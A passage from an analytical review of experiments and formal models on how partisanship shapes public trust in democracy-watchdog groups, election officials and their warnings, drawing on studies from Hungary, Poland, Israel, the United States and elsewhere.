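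The table also shows that left and right hardly disagreed about conservative groups, which the left rated 0.50 and the right 0.47. Almost all the disagreement was about liberal groups. If people simply preferred their own side, they would probably have disagreed about both kinds. Perhaps left-wing Israelis think better of civil groups in general, or years of attacks by right-wing politicians had hurt liberal groups' reputation among right-wing voters. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because the researchers could not assign people's politics at random.

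Two other features of the study call for caution. The organizations were real, so a right-wing respondent may have disliked a liberal group for something it had done, not only for its ideology. Efrat and Yair also left centrists out of the comparison, though they were about a quarter of the sample and may be the people whose opinion of a watchdog group is easiest to change.

Kalin found a similar pattern. In all three countries, people who trusted their government more saw the same rules as less repressive and supported them more. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect party loyalty. The Hungarian result is also hard to interpret because the government changed during the months of his fieldwork, and Kalin does not say whether Hungarian respondents were judging Orbán's government or Magyar's. If trust works the same way under both governments, some Tisza voters who condemned Fidesz's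 restrictions might accept similar ones from Magyar.

A donor's name can also influence which side people take. *The public opinion effects of antisemitic elite cues* (Hamrak, Jenne and colleagues, October 2025) tested the effect of George Soros's name on 2,300 Hungarians in an online survey. The article does not date the survey, but the journal received the manuscript in November 2024, so the respondents very probably answered while Fidesz was in power. The experiment imitated the government's "national consultations," questionnaires that asked citizens about policies in leading terms and often linked those policies to Soros.

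The respondents rated nine policies, including aid to Africa, renewable energy and the legalization of marijuana. Halfway through, a message told them that Soros supported the remaining policies. The researchers randomly placed each policy before or after the message, so they could compare ratings of the same policy with and without his endorsement.

On a scale from 0 to 100, Soros's endorsement lowered support among government voters by about 2.6 points and raised it among opposition voters by about 1.4. The two groups had been about 9 points apart on average, so the endorsement widened the gap by almost half. These effects are small, but Hungarians had already heard about Soros for years, and a single sentence could hardly have told them anything new. The effect was larger among people who identified strongly with their party.

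Hamrak and colleagues also tested whether antisemitism explained the effect. Half of the respondents first read a statement that many people think Jews have too much influence over finance, business and the media. Reading it did not strengthen the effect of Soros's name. The researchers warn that people may reject an openly antisemitic statement and still respond to antisemitic hints, so the result does not show that the government's campaign was free of antisemitism.

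The finding for government voters is firmer than the one for opposition voters, which loses statistical significance in some simpler versions of the analysis. The researchers did not register their plan in advance. They all worked at Central European University, which Soros founded, and they state that this did not influence the results. When they repeated the experiment in the United States, they found no effect, probably because fewer Americans had heard attacks on him. A donor's name apparently changes opinions only when people already know it as a party symbol.

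One of the nine policies was letting civil organizations work without government interference. Government voters supported it 25.5 points less than opposition voters did, the widest gap on any of the policies. The gap on making asylum easier for Syrians was only 17.6 points. Soros's endorsement also reduced government voters' support for free civil organizations by slightly more than the average. The experiment did not test attitudes toward a particular watchdog group, but it suggests that one funded by Soros may lose government voters while its own supporters grow more enthusiastic.

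### Power grabs in the name of democracy

Governments that weaken institutions often say they are defending democracy, which is also what watchdog groups say when they object. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, tested whether this claim helps the government. They surveyed 3,008 Americans between 1 and 5 November 2024, just before the presidential election. Respondents read an invented news article about a state legislature that had passed a bill letting the secretary of state appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. The researchers varied which party had passed the bill and whether that party gave no justification, claimed a mandate from voters, or said the other party threatened democracy.

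On a scale from 0 to 1, people supported the bill 0.10 more when their own party had passed it. Justifying the bill with a mandate added 0.004 and justifying it with a threat added 0.01, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. After reading the article, only 56 percent of people could say which party had passed the bill, and 59 percent could identify the justification. Among attentive readers, the justifications added 0.05 and 0.06, but the effect of party rose to 0.27.

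In Poland, Bor and Mazepus surveyed 2,000 people between December 2024 and February 2025 about changes to the council that oversees broadcasting. This time they made inattentive people read the article again. They also compared each person's favorite party with the one they liked least, which helps explain why the effect of party was twice as large, at 0.20. The democratic justifications helped a little when the favorite party used them, with the mandate adding 0.06 and the threat 0.08, but had no effect when the disliked party did.

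This is good news for watchdog groups, since a government can't easily talk the public into accepting a power grab. But Bor and Mazepus note that calling a policy undemocratic might be equally ineffective. If party loyalty matters more to people than the government's reasons, it may also matter more than a watchdog group's reasons.

The American article quoted an invented watchdog group, Democracy for the Future, which it described as non-partisan. The group warned that the governor could "usurp control over election results." Even so, people whose own party had passed the bill were on average slightly more for it than against it. The warning appeared in every version of the article, so nobody can tell whether it had any effect. Bor and Mazepus think the gap between the parties might have been wider without the criticism in the article.

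There is some evidence for that from Britain, where voters were less likely to choose a politician who behaved in an authoritarian way if other legislators criticized him or her, especially if those legislators had something to lose by speaking out (Hobolt and Osnabruegge 2024, *Replication Data for: Countering Authoritarian Behavior in Democracies*). But those critics were politicians, and a watchdog group might not have the same effect.

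### Longer campaigns and distant donors

An experiment measures the effect of reading one text once, whereas Fidesz attacked Hungarian groups for more than a decade. Georgia gives some idea of the longer-term effects, because its ruling party, Georgian Dream, has also campaigned against civil groups. Zachary Fabos, a researcher at CRRC Georgia, found in a 2024 survey that the party's supporters were increasingly likely to distrust such groups. People who trusted pro-government media had also become less trusting of the groups, while those who trusted opposition-leaning media had become more trusting. The campaign may have caused this, though people also choose media that suit their opinions. Either way, the small effects of foreign money in the experiments don't prove that years of talk about it are harmless.

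Donors abroad may respond differently from voters at home. In *Navigating Hostility*, Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025) asked likely donors in the United States to choose between non-profits working in other countries. The donors were less willing to support a group if they learned that its host government criticized or legally restricted it. Most of them probably had no party loyalty in the country concerned, so a government's attack can cost a group donations even from people with no obvious reason to side with the government. Financial transparency and accountability could offset some of the loss. In Hungary, however, the Sovereignty Protection Office used groups' published accounts against them. Publishing accounts may therefore help a group more with foreign donors than with voters who support a hostile government.

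### A group that people already think is neutral

None of these experiments started with a group that respondents were known to consider neutral. Efrat and Yair's organizations were recognizably liberal or conservative. Kalin asked about rules for civil groups in general, and Soros had been a party symbol in Hungary for years. Bor and Mazepus's article called its invented group non-partisan, but they did not test whether readers believed this, and the group had no record to check.

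The experiments therefore help explain how people treat a group once they see it as partisan. They don't show what makes people see it that way, which matters more to a group that is still seen as nonpartisan. One criticism of the governing party might be enough, or it might take ten, or voters might forgive any number if the group had criticized the other party just as harshly.

Researchers could test this by choosing a group that voters of both parties trust and asking those voters whether it would judge both parties alike. They could then show them a report by the group criticizing a randomly chosen party, and ask again. Some versions could mention that the group had criticized the other party for doing the same thing when that party was in power. That would show whether a record like the Polish Helsinki Foundation's objection to Civic Platform's judges in 2015 protects a group's reputation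 among voters who hadn't known about that record.

Experiments in which a respected institution endorses a candidate come closer to this test, because many people already trust the institution. But an endorsement is openly partisan, which a warning about the courts need not be.

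## Experiments on taking sides and on unexpected messengers

In October 2020 *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president. Its editors argued that Donald Trump had mishandled the pandemic and that Biden would do better. In summer 2021, Zhang measured how the endorsement affected trust in the journal (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

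### What the endorsement cost

Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans online. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. He then compared the two groups separately among Trump supporters and among Biden supporters.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of the sample to roughly the bottom fifth.

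| Trust that... | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

The endorsement lowered all four kinds of trust among Trump supporters. Among Biden supporters, only the gain in the first row was statistically significant.

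Trump supporters who read about the endorsement also became less willing to read the journal. While the Delta variant of the coronavirus was spreading, Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. People could also choose none of these. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23 percent of those who had. Zhang found hardly any sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of how Biden and Trump would handle the pandemic or use science.

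The loss of trust depended on what people had expected. Before showing participants anything, Zhang asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. An endorsement therefore seems to do the most damage when the other side still thinks an organization is neutral. PiS voters already rated KOD about as low as the opposition parties, so backing a candidate could do little further harm to its standing with them, but it could have badly hurt a group that they did not yet connect with any party.

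Trust in scientists generally fell much less, and Zhang warns that this drop may occur only with journals as famous as *Nature*, which people may see as representing all of science. In Guatemala, though, some civic groups' links to politicians also hurt groups without such links.

Zhang did not test whether Trump supporters would have reacted the same way if *Nature* had criticized Trump without endorsing Biden. This matters to watchdog groups that criticize presidents without endorsing anyone, because criticism alone might do much of the same damage. Zhang also told half of his respondents about the endorsement, so his results don't show how much trust *Nature* lost in the country as a whole, where many people never heard of it.

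### A scientist takes a position

An organization can take a public position without endorsing a candidate. Zhang points out in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, a summary for general readers, that scientists who campaign for a policy do not necessarily lose credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) note in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* that many climate scientists fear they will lose credibility if they do.

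John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this fear in 2014 and published the results in 2017. One of the colleagues describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. In the most neutral version, he reported a recent finding. In three others, he discussed the risks of climate change, weighed the pros and cons of several policies, or called for action without saying what kind. In the last two, he argued for limiting carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants or for building more nuclear plants.

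Wilson lost credibility only when he argued for nuclear power, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. The researchers' explanation is that the position he took mattered more than the fact that he took one. This fits better than the explanation in the publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), which suggests that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific policy. Limiting emissions from coal plants is just as specific, and Wilson lost no credibility when he argued for that. Nuclear power has usually been more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, so people were probably not punishing him for sounding left-wing.

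Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people did whichever post they read. Staying neutral would not have solved his problem with them.

A watchdog group's request that a government withdraw a bill is closer to Wilson's coal post than to *Nature*'s endorsement. But Wilson criticized no party, and respondents considered all his posts more scientific than political. When a governing party writes a bill to weaken the courts, a group can hardly oppose the bill without seeming to oppose the party. The researchers also did not test rallies, opinion articles or advocacy by an institution. In a commentary published with the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned his colleagues not to take it as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

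### Republicans who vouched for the 2020 election

After Trump claimed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election, 64 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in its fairness, compared with 11 percent of Democrats, according to a survey cited in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026). Republican politicians who said Biden had won fairly were speaking against their own interest, because they were admitting their party's defeat.

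*Why the January 6 hearings could be a game changer* (Clayton and Willer, 2022) describes an experiment with more than 2,100 Republican voters. Some saw real statements by Republicans who accepted the election result, including former president George W. Bush, Senator Susan Collins and Trump's former attorney general William Barr. Others saw similar statements by Democrats, or nothing about the election. Those who saw the Republican statements were five percentage points more likely to call the election legitimate than those in either other group, and six points more likely to say they trusted American elections.

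This is good evidence that the messenger mattered, since Democrats had made much the same point, but it doesn't show why. Republicans may have believed Bush because he was speaking against his party's interest, or simply because he was a Republican. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing Republicans a Democrat who vouches for an election that the Democrats lost. The answer would help a watchdog group decide whom to recruit. If shared loyalty matters most, the group needs members of the governing party. If speaking against one's own interest is enough, a left-wing judge who defends a right-wing government's lawful decision might also be believed.

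Clayton and Willer found that people who had seen the Republican statements estimated that more Republican leaders accepted the result, and that people who gave higher estimates trusted elections more. This suggests that voters were partly following what they took to be their party's view, although the link between estimates and trust is only a correlation.

It could also help explain why another experiment, by Wuttke and colleagues, found no effect. That experiment used messages from only two Republicans, Senator Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger, the former governor of California. Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues (2023) say in their research review, *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System*, that it is unclear whether the number of messengers or their identity made the difference. Two dissenters may tell voters little about where their party stands.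 Republicans may also have stopped thinking of Schwarzenegger, a longtime critic of Trump, as one of them.

Organizers have nevertheless built campaigns around the idea. Freedom House's *As False US Election Narratives Multiply* (2024) describes a network of mostly Republican election officials who urged other conservatives to affirm that American elections were sound. Another effort, RightCount, recruited veterans, firefighters, religious leaders and small-business owners to reassure their neighbors. Freedom House calls this work promising but reports no measurements of its effect.

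### Observers and election officials

Election observers are useful only if people believe them. After Tunisia's 2014 elections, the political scientists Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather ran an experiment in which they told people about observers from different places. Hearing about Arab League observers did the most to make the elections credible, even though the League had a poor international reputation for monitoring elections. Tunisians saw its observers as relatively capable and unbiased. Voters may therefore not believe the monitors that impress foreign experts.

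Bush and Prather found that information about capable, unbiased international monitors increased Americans' confidence in the 2016 presidential election. In a 2022 survey cited by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, 61 percent of Americans said nonpartisan poll watchers would make them more confident in the results, and 43 percent said the same of partisan ones. People can't always predict what will persuade them, but the 18-point gap suggests that many at least value neutrality.

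State and local election officials may have a similar advantage. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked Americans whom they trusted to judge whether elections were fair. Half chose these officials, and only 17 percent chose the leaders of their own party. In the weeks after the 2022 midterms, the researchers then tested ten videos made by officials in an experiment with more than 8,300 people. Most of the videos were dry explanations of how officials run elections or protect the vote. The comparison groups watched advertisements for cars or insurance.

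In Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County, videos of about 30 seconds by local officials raised trust in the state's own elections by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale. That is about a fifth of the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans, a large effect for such short videos. Trust rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The videos raised trust in other states' elections much less, so people were probably responding to what the officials told them and not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

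All of these American experiments tested reassurance, such as a Georgia official explaining how the state checks signatures. But a watchdog group that warns of a threat to the courts is usually accusing someone, and it may be harder to persuade people to accept a warning about their own party. The British experiment, in which critics with something to lose were especially effective, is closer to a test of such warnings.

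### Warnings that name no party

A group could also try to avoid party loyalty by describing the danger without saying who is responsible. Orosz, Salamon and colleagues tried this with 1,175 Hungarian adults in *Cracks in the System*. One group read historical testimonies and expert comments about how authoritarian governments gain power gradually through small legal steps. A second group read about signs that an authoritarian government is weakening, such as deserting allies, contradictory official messages, and people starting to laugh at it. A third group read about healthy competition. Everyone then wrote an explanation of the main idea for a younger person. The exercise took less than 15 minutes.

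The participants next judged five statements an authoritarian leader might make, including "Independent courts must not stand in the way of the nation's interests." On a six-point scale, agreement averaged 2.82 in the comparison group and 2.53 among people who had read about a weakening government. People who had read that text were also more outraged by the statements and more likely to see them as a threat to democracy. Agreement averaged 2.72 among people who had read about gradual erosion, too close to the comparison group's average to count as a difference. They were somewhat more outraged than the comparison group, but the text had no other clear effect on how they judged the statements.

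The researchers had predicted that the text on gradual erosion would help people recognize authoritarian language more than the other text would. They suggest that Hungarians had already been hearing about erosion for more than a decade, while the other text gave them hope that things could change. This is awkward for watchdog groups, which usually warn about gradual erosion.

The effects hardly differed between people who preferred the government and those who preferred the opposition. That is encouraging, but the sample was divided among three texts and two political camps, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. One of the researchers, Péter Krekó, has led Political Capital, one of the Hungarian election watchdogs, but the team registered its predictions in advance and reported that the main one had failed.

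The participants also read about the 2025 bill on the transparency of public life. Both texts made people feel more negative about the government that proposed it, but neither changed support for the bill or made people feel clearly warmer toward the organizations it targeted. A general warning may therefore make people more alert to authoritarian language without helping a group that needs them to oppose a particular law.

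Mazepus (2026), in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?*, asked how people react when they learn what a reform would do and, in some versions, whose reform it is. In late 2021, while PiS governed Poland, she asked 1,040 Polish adults to imagine that a party had won a majority in a fair election. For some it was a party they supported, for others a party they opposed, and for the rest "one of the political parties." Each person then judged four reforms. Three weakened limits on power, by changing how judges are appointed, removing the limit on presidential terms or making protests harder to organize. The fourth moved the deadline for tax returns. Each description gave the government's reason for the reform and stated its main consequence.

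| Reform | Average support (1 to 7) | Extra support when one's own party proposed it, compared with an opposed party |
|---|---|---|
| Tax deadline | 4.09 | 0.43 |
| Appointment of judges | 3.48 | 0.93 |
| Presidential term limit | 2.94 | 0.67 |
| Registration of protests | 2.82 | 0.55 |

People distinguished between a change in the tax calendar and a change in the limits on power. Average support for the tax reform and the protest reform differed by 1.27 points, more than any of the gaps produced by party. People made this distinction without a watchdog group telling them which reforms to worry about, but the texts did explain what each reform would do, which a government would often prefer to leave out.

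When the text named no party, support for a reform was generally about as low as when people imagined it came from a party they opposed. The exception was the reform of judges' appointments, which people liked even less when it came from a party they opposed. For the other reforms, loyalty made people more lenient toward their own side, while dislike of the other side added little to their opposition. A group that explains a bill without mentioning its author might therefore start with a fairly skeptical audience, but the governing party's supporters would lose some of that skepticism once they learned whose bill it was.

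PiS voters supported the reforms more than voters of Tusk's Civic Coalition did, but knowing which party was behind a reform affected both groups similarly. Some people who read about an unnamed party probably pictured PiS, since it was in power and had changed the courts. The sample was urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and it included too few PiS voters. About a third of participants also failed at least one comprehension check. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters don't care about limits on power.

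### After the survey

These experiments mostly measured opinions minutes after people had seen one or a few messages, before anyone could reply. But a government may reply to watchdog groups every day, and in the Soros experiment a single sentence was enough to shift some opinions. In earlier research by Clayton and others, Trump supporters who repeatedly saw Trump's tweets questioning American elections lost confidence in elections and became more likely to think they were rigged.

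The 2020 election shows how quickly an effect can disappear. According to Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, one study found that journalists' corrections before the vote reduced belief in fraud among both Democrats and Republicans. After the vote, when Trump had lost and was saying that the election had been stolen, the corrections no longer reduced that belief among Republicans. This is a reason not to rely on the gains in the other experiments, although *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* reports that accurate information can have a lasting effect.

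The messenger's reputation can also change. Clayton and Willer found that the Republican statements did not hurt voters' opinion of the Republican Party, but they don't report what voters thought afterward of Bush, Collins or Barr. They hoped the January 6 hearings would restore trust. Liz Cheney, a conservative congresswoman from Wyoming who helped lead the hearings, lost her Republican primary by a wide margin a month after their article appeared. In 2024, she and the retired judge J. Michael Luttig both backed Kamala Harris. After that, a Trump voter who heard either of them warn about Trump had little reason to think of the speaker as a fellow Republican.

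## Models of why warnings are believed or discounted

The experiments found that people may believe one speaker and ignore another who says much the same thing. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can explain this without assuming that anyone is irrational. It also shows how a government can make an accurate warning useless without answering it.

### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule tells people how far a new piece of evidence should change a belief. Evidence supports a claim if it would turn up more often when the claim is true than when it is false, and the support is stronger the bigger the difference. Let *T* mean that a reform is a real threat and *W* that a group warns about it. Then

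P(*T* | *W*) = P(*W* | *T*) × P(*T*) / [P(*W* | *T*) × P(*T*) + P(*W* | not *T*) × P(not *T*)]

P(*T*) is the probability a citizen assigns to a threat before the warning, and P(*T* | *W*) is the probability she should assign to it afterward. P(*W* | *T*) is how often the group warns when a threat is real, and P(*W* | not *T*) is how often it warns when a reform is harmless.

Suppose a government wants to change how judges are appointed, and a citizen thinks the change has a 20 percent chance of being a real threat to the courts. A group she considers even-handed then warns against it. She believes the group warns against 90 percent of real threats and 10 percent of harmless changes. Out of 100 such changes, 20 would be real threats, and the group would warn against 18 of them. It would also warn against 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Eighteen of its 26 warnings would be right, so she should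 now put the chance of a real threat at about 69 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for two other speakers. All figures are percentages.

| Who might warn | Warns if the threat is real | Warns if the reform is harmless | Chance of a threat after a warning | Chance of a threat after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed group | 90 | 10 | 69 | 3 |
| Group she thinks is partisan | 95 | 70 | 25 | 4 |
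| Member of the governing party | 50 | 2 | 86 | 11 |

The partisan group catches the most real threats, but its warning hardly changes her mind because it would probably have complained anyway. How much a warning changes her mind depends on the messenger's rate of true alarms divided by its rate of false alarms (the first column of figures divided by the second). This ratio is 9 for the even-handed group, about 1.4 for the partisan one and 25 for the party member. The party member keeps quiet about half of all real threats, but he almost never attacks his own party without cause. This is one reason to believe people who speak against their own side's interest, and it fits the experiment in which Republicans vouched for the 2020 election.

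The rates in the table are the citizen's beliefs, so a government can weaken a warning without mentioning the reform. If it persuades her that the even-handed group objects to 60 percent of harmless reforms, the group's warning raises her estimate of the chance of a threat to 27 percent instead of 69, even though the group has not changed its conduct. In *Blaming the Refs*, Ozkaraca and Pratt find something similar with election monitors. Credible monitors still strongly influence how people judge an election, but a government's attacks can weaken that influence among foreign elites.

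The citizen's starting belief matters too. If she had seen only a 5 percent chance of a threat, the even-handed group's warning would have raised her estimate to 32 percent. This is a problem for groups that warn early. *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies* (Capoccia 2026) describes a paradox of timing: leaders who threaten democracy are easiest to defeat at the start, when people are least sure there is a threat. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy 2026) adds that even committed defenders of democracy often disagree about whether a legal-looking reform is dangerous. A reform may do no harm by itself and only make later abuses possible. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg 2025) models that situation and concludes that doubt about a government's intentions can let backsliding happen even when citizens oppose authoritarian rule.

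### A source that might be crying wolf

The citizen in the example had a settled view of each speaker. In *Propaganda, Alternative Media, and Accountability in Fragile Democracies*, Li, Raiha and Shotts (2022) examine what happens when voters don't know whether a source is honest.

The model has five players: an incumbent, a challenger, the mainstream media, an alternative source and a voter. The incumbent chooses between two policies, only one of which is good for the voter. A competent incumbent can find out which by making an effort, while an incompetent one has to guess. A subversive incumbent also guesses, but controls the mainstream media and will undermine democracy if re-elected.

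The mainstream media say whether the policy was right. They are usually correct under an ordinary incumbent, and they always praise a subversive one. The alternative source, which the government does not control, says whether the incumbent is subversive. A truthful source is always right, and a malicious one always accuses the incumbent of subversion. The voter sees the policy and both reports, but doesn't know whether the incumbent is subversive or whether the alternative source is truthful. She then keeps the incumbent or elects the challenger.

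Li and colleagues had broadcasters and websites in mind. Their examples are Canal N, which helped bring down President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, and the American commentator Alex Jones, who called Barack Obama a "would-be dictator." A watchdog group also fits their definition, since it is independent of the government and some voters doubt its motives.

If the source is very likely to be truthful, voters remove the incumbents it accuses and judge the others on their work. If it is very likely to be malicious, voters ignore it and rely on the mainstream media, so a subversive incumbent can win through propaganda. Voters know that praise for the incumbent may be false, but they can't recognize a true warning because a malicious source would make the same accusation against an honest incumbent.

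In between, a source can do harm. Voters may trust it enough to act on its accusations while competent incumbents expect to face false ones, so the incumbents stop trying. Let φ be the chance that the source is malicious, *q* the chance that the mainstream media judge a policy correctly, and *k* the cost of effort, when holding office is worth 1. Effort raises the incumbent's chance of praise from one half to *q*, but praise helps only if the source makes no false accusation. A competent incumbent therefore makes the effort only if

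(*q* − ½) × (1 − φ) ≥ *k*

If *q* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.15, she gives up once φ passes 50 percent. The point at which voters stop listening also depends on the model's other values. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the incumbent is subversive, and half of all other incumbents are competent. A competent incumbent is worth 1 to the voter, an incompetent one 0, a subversive one −0.2 and the challenger 0.35. Voters then act on accusations until φ reaches about 80 percent. Between 50 and 80 percent, the source still gets subversive incumbents removed, but no incumbent has a reason to govern well. Governments that complain about reckless accusations therefore have a point, even if their motives are selfish.

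Independent sources help most when they are truthful and voters know it. Such a source can also help an honest incumbent. If the challenger is appealing, voters who have only the mainstream media may vote out an incumbent despite good reports about her, because the reports could be propaganda. When a trusted source makes no accusation, it removes that doubt, and she can win on her record.

### When caution backfires

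Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo of the University of Chicago modeled an honest overseer that, unlike the truthful source in the previous model, can make mistakes and must decide how much evidence is enough. Steimer (2026) explains their result in *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*. Because incumbents sometimes do things that look suspicious but harm nobody, an honest overseer waits for strong evidence, hoping people will believe its rare warnings. But if honest overseers seldom speak, a larger share of the criticism people hear comes from overseers who would criticize the incumbent whatever he did.

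Suppose the citizen in the earlier example thinks a group is equally likely to be even-handed or partisan. An even-handed group warns 90 percent of the time when there is a threat and 10 percent of the time when there is none. For a partisan group, the figures are 95 and 70 percent. If the group warns, the citizen puts the chance of a threat at 37 percent, up from 20. The citizen also puts the chance that the group is partisan at 74 percent, up from 50, because partisan groups warn more often.

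Now suppose she knows that even-handed groups have become much stricter, and warn in only 50 percent of real cases and 1 percent of harmless ones. If she were certain that this group was even-handed, its warning would raise her estimate of the chance of a threat to 93 percent. Because she isn't certain, her estimate rises to only 34 percent, lower than after a warning under the old standards, and she is now 87 percent sure that the group is partisan. With a milder change, to 80 and 2 percent, her estimate would have risen to 38 percent, slightly higher than under the old standards. A group that people only half trust can therefore gain a little from being more careful, but it can't earn their trust just by warning less often.

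Gulotty and Luo also describe a better outcome. If incumbents reliably lose office when they are criticized, they avoid even harmless acts that look suspicious. Nearly all criticism is then justified, and voters have little reason to worry about the critic's motives.

### Believing the warning and voting for the government anyway

Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, studies a problem that remains even when everyone believes the warning. Svolik (2017), in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, assumes that voters see exactly how much an incumbent manipulates an election. They all dislike manipulation equally, but they also care about policy. A voter whose ideal policy is *x* prefers incumbent A to challenger B if

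(*x* − *x*<sub>B</sub>)² − (*x* − *x*<sub>A</sub>)² > γμ²

The left side measures how much closer A's policy is to what she wants. On the right, μ is the incumbent's unfair advantage in the vote and γ is how much voters care about fairness.

Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, with the challenger at −0.25 and the incumbent at 0.25. Let γ be 2, and let the incumbent unfairly shift 10 percent of the vote from the challenger to himself, so that μ is 0.2. His supporters closest to the center, 8 percent of the electorate, stop supporting him because of this, but he still finishes with 52 percent of the vote. If half of all voters were at the two ends of the scale, he would lose only 4 percent of the electorate and finish with 56 percent. The voters already know everything a watchdog group could tell them, so making the group more credible would not change either result.

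The case of the citizen and the judges shows the difference between the two problems. Let *p* be how likely she thinks the threat is after hearing the warning, *D* the harm she thinks a real threat would do, and *L* what she thinks she would lose if the other party governed. She votes against the government if *p* × *D* is greater than *L*. If *L* is half of *D*, she needs *p* to be above 50 percent, so the even-handed group can persuade her but the partisan one can't. The partisan group's problem is disbelief, which a better reputation would fix. If *L* is greater than *D*, she will vote for the government even if she is certain that the warning is true. She is indifferent only in the sense that the warning doesn't affect her vote, and she may still care a great deal about the courts.

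To overcome a voter's indifference, someone has to make the alternative easier to accept or convince her that the harm would be greater. In *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), a Democracy Paradox interview published in March, a month before Hungary's election, Svolik pointed out that Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, was not much more liberal than Orbán. Fidesz supporters would have to give up less to vote for him than for a left-wing challenger. Magyar's victory fits this argument but doesn't prove that this was why he won. Leaders can also make the harm seem smaller by making voters think they have less to lose. *Building Tolerance for Backsliding by Trash-Talking Democracy* (2025), a study of Mexico, argues that leaders can win tolerance for backsliding by persuading voters that their democracy is already broken.

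In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik (2019) uses surveys in which people choose between invented candidates, some of whom take an undemocratic position. In 2016, he asked Venezuelans to choose between a left-wing candidate who would keep a biased electoral system and a right-wing one who would make the electoral commission independent. A narrow majority chose the right-wing candidate, but most people on the left stayed with theirs. Across Venezuela, Turkey and the United States, moderates punished undemocratic candidates the most. They had less to lose by switching sides than strong partisans did, though they did not value democracy more.

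In *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization*, a report Svolik also worked on, Avramovska, Bíró-Nagy and colleagues describe a similar survey of 1,014 Hungarians in summer 2023. Each person made 20 choices between a Fidesz candidate and one from another party. Taking an undemocratic position lowered a candidate's support by 4.8 percentage points on average, while belonging to the respondent's favorite party raised it by 36. Most respondents could recognize undemocratic behavior. For example, 72 percent considered it undemocratic to ban civil organizations that receive foreign money.

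Among people who had voted for Fidesz in 2022, 37 percent said Hungary was not governed democratically. Some may have changed their minds after voting, but the figure suggests that many Fidesz voters already accepted the watchdogs' main claim. More evidence about the courts would probably have made little difference to them.

### Loyalty, fear and selection

The line between disbelief and indifference is less clear in practice, because people may change what they believe to suit what they want. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2022) asked roughly 3,300 Americans how democratic politicians' actions were, randomly varying whether the politician broke democratic rules and whether the policy was left-wing or right-wing. People on both the left and the right judged the same violation more leniently if they liked the policy. Those on the right rated undemocratic right-wing behavior as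 at least as democratic as ordinary left-wing behavior. Surveys of more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies showed the same general tendency, though it was weaker in old, well-functioning democracies.

If Krishnarajan is right, many voters who seem to trade democracy for policy don't think they are giving up any democracy. Svolik responds by first asking people about the same practice in an unnamed foreign country, then having them choose between candidates about 15 minutes later. Most of those who accept an undemocratic candidate have already called the practice undemocratic. Both researchers could be right about the same person, who may know that prosecuting journalists is undemocratic and still find a reason why it is acceptable when her own party does it. A watchdog group might persuade such a voter by getting her to agree to a rule before she learns who has broken it, though neither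 study tested this.

Partisans can also disagree about a warning without motivated reasoning. Suppose two neighbors both think a threat has a 20 percent chance of being real, and then hear the same group warn about it. One believes the group warns 90 percent of the time when a threat is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. The other believes those rates are 95 and 70 percent. The first should now put the chance of a real threat at 69 percent and the second at 25 percent. Neither has reasoned badly, though at least one is wrong about the group. Such differences could explain some of the gap between left and right in Efrat and Yair's Israeli experiment.

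Fear can also lead voters to tolerate abuses they recognize. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, the researchers' summary of their own study, argues that people may let their party break the rules if they expect the other side to do it first. A warning that party A is about to abuse its power could therefore make people who believe it more willing to let party B do the same.

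The models also leave out how groups choose their cases. Suppose a group carefully examines only the government's reforms. Each of its warnings deserves as much weight as one from an even-handed group with the same error rates. But its silence about the opposition is not evidence either way, because it hasn't looked. A group can be reliable without being even-handed, so a voter choosing between two parties needs to know whether it has examined both.

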